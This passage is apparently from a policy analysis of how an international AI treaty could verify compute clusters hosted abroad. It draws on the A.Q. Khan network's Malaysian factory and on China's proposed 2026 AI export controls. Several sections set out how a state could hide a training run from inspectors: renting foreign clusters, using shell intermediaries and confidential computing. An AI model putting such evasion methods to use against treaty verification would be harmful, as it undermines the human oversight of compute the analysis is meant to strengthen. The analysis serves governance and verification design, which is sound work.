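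Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member with a facility in a non-member country must take all necessary measures to ensure that inspectors can visit it. An AI agreement could similarly allow companies to rent large clusters only from hosts that had agreed to admit inspectors, even if those hosts had not joined the whole treaty. MIRI points to Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

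Verification is easier when only the user's state is outside the agreement than when only the host state is. MIRI's draft would let companies from states outside the agreement rent chips remotely, because the machines would still be under inspection. Its commentary says the parties could ban these rentals if necessary.

Without any declarations, the verifier would have to search for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, and 10,000 to 30,000 with more than 0.1 megawatts. They warn that high power use does not show that a building contains AI chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, INF's cluster in Jakarta needs about 4.6 megawatts, so a search limited to the largest sites would miss it.

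### The Khan network's Malaysian factory

In the early 2000s, a smuggling network used a Malaysian factory to supply Libya's secret nuclear weapons program. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, led the network. Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. The order required about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*.

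The network divided the work among several workshops. The Malaysian one, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), was to make thousands of aluminum components in 14 types, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports. SCOPE looked like an ordinary supplier. It belonged to a publicly traded oil and gas group, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network*. Malaysian police said SCOPE built its factory to fill a $3.4 million order from Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company (Taipei Times (2004)).

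SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it did not know where they would end up. A Malaysian police report, published by Iran Watch, adds that the parts could not form a complete centrifuge. SCOPE's account is plausible because its customer, the Dubai company, had no visible link to Libya. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, about the network's South African suppliers, reports that Khan's associates exploited businessmen "wittingly or unwittingly".

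SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to a company statement summarized in OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. Somebody in Dubai relabeled the last one "used machinery" and transferred it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Officials removed five containers of parts from the ship in the Italian port of Taranto in October 2003, but the three earlier shipments had evidently got through.

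Spying, not paperwork, exposed the shipment. The CIA had infiltrated the factory, and satellites tracked the cargo to Dubai, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. Malaysia began its own investigation after American and British intelligence services told it about the parts. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Libya had not signed Additional Protocols at the time. Even under one, Malaysia could have reported SCOPE's exports only if it knew they were centrifuge parts.

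Like Apex, the shell company in the Megaspeed case, the Dubai company put another name between the supplier and the end user. The main difference is that the centrifuge parts were useless until they reached Libya, so Western governments had weeks to stop a ship. A rented cluster can be used where it is, and the renter only has to send the trained model home, so there may be no shipment to seize.

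In other respects a cluster is easier to find, because it stays in one building for years, uses a lot of electricity and needs a tenant who keeps paying. SCOPE may have had no document that mentioned Libya, but a data center operator has a contract and usage records, and often knows the real customer.

### Is compute easier to hide abroad?

A state that hosts a cluster abroad can claim that a private company rented the machines without permission, and the host can claim that it knew only about the local tenant. Both claims may be hard to disprove. Inspectors also need the cooperation of at least one more government, which may not want to lose the tenant's money.

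A state that hides compute abroad loses control over the people who know about it. At home, it can put a training run on a military base and threaten anyone who talks. In Malaysia or Singapore, the landlord, the operator's staff and the bank are subject to another country's laws. Singapore's server-fraud case began with an anonymous tip. The host country's courts can also order companies to produce documents, and its police can raid the building.

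The operator can also disconnect the tenant, and a supplier can interrupt an expansion, as Nvidia did in November 2026. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists espionage, sabotage, price increases and political interference among the risks of relying on compute in another country. A government that trained a secret military model abroad would have to keep that model, one of its most valuable files, in a building that another state could search.

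Encryption reduces this risk. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a customer use rented machines without exposing its data to the cloud provider. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined hacker. The feature would make it harder for an honest provider to see what a customer was training, though the provider would still have billing records.

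A state with enough chips and no inspectors at home would probably keep its most secret work in domestic data centers. Foreign hosting makes more sense for a state that can't get the chips, as with China today, or one whose own data centers are under close inspection. An agreement that covered only domestic territory would push cheating toward foreign clusters.

### Chips from outside the US supply chain

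The US government's influence over foreign data centers comes mostly from Nvidia's dominance. A cluster of Chinese chips in Malaysia might not need an American license, and American companies couldn't limit its growth by refusing to sell it more chips. Chinese chip makers can't yet meet demand at home, so large clusters of Chinese chips abroad are probably still rare.

A treaty could cover these chips by basing its rules on computing power rather than manufacturer. MIRI's draft does this and lists CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei, as an example of a cluster that states would have to declare. Under the draft, inspectors would also track AI chips from the factory onward, and production would stop wherever they couldn't. Tracking Chinese chips this way would require access to factories that Beijing considers strategically important.

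Without that access, comparing declarations becomes less reliable. When a Chinese firm uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the exporting country's figures come from companies with no obvious reason to protect Beijing. If the chips are Chinese too, the supplier and the tenant answer to the same government, and the host country's import records might then be the only independent count.

### China's draft controls and the talks with Washington

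Beijing may soon have better records of where Chinese models run abroad because of export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026. The controls would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to a model through an API, the interface that lets other programs use it.

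*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television described using a Chinese model through a website or app as a service, and putting the model on servers abroad as a transfer of technology. It is less clear how Beijing would treat a Chinese company that runs its own model on rented servers in Johor and sells access online, since that involves both.

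If the final rules cover such a company, China's government would learn which restricted models its companies were running abroad, and perhaps in which data centers. That is much of what it would need for a control-based declaration. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said the registration requirement would apply immediately, even to exports already under way.

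The draft, however, is meant to keep Chinese technology under Beijing's control, and nothing reported about it would require China to share the records. It may also miss some training, because a company that sends ordinary code and data to a foreign cluster and trains a new model there might not be exporting a restricted model. Openly released models are another gap, because anyone can download them and run them anywhere.

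One part of the draft could keep some work out of foreign clusters. It would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). The public could comment on the proposals until 15 November.

The United States and China could also discuss foreign clusters in the AI talks they agreed to start after President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026. Axios reported that the arrangement included a channel for AI incidents. None of the public accounts mentions rented compute, and the two governments are far from agreeing on a treaty like MIRI's.

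A confidential exchange of lists would be a more modest start. In one stage of MIRI's plan for reaching a full agreement, the two countries would tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centers. They could add clusters in third countries and invite host countries such as Malaysia or Japan to confirm the entries for their territory. The United States would also have a lot to disclose, since American companies operate many data centers abroad.

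The November rule makes such an exchange awkward for China. If Beijing listed a large cluster in Malaysia that had no US license, BIS could use the entry to cut off the operator's supplies. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to protect the commercial secrets it receives, but an AI exchange would need a stronger promise that Washington would not use the declarations to enforce its export controls. The US government might find that hard to accept, because it would have to tolerate some of the clusters the rule was written to stop.
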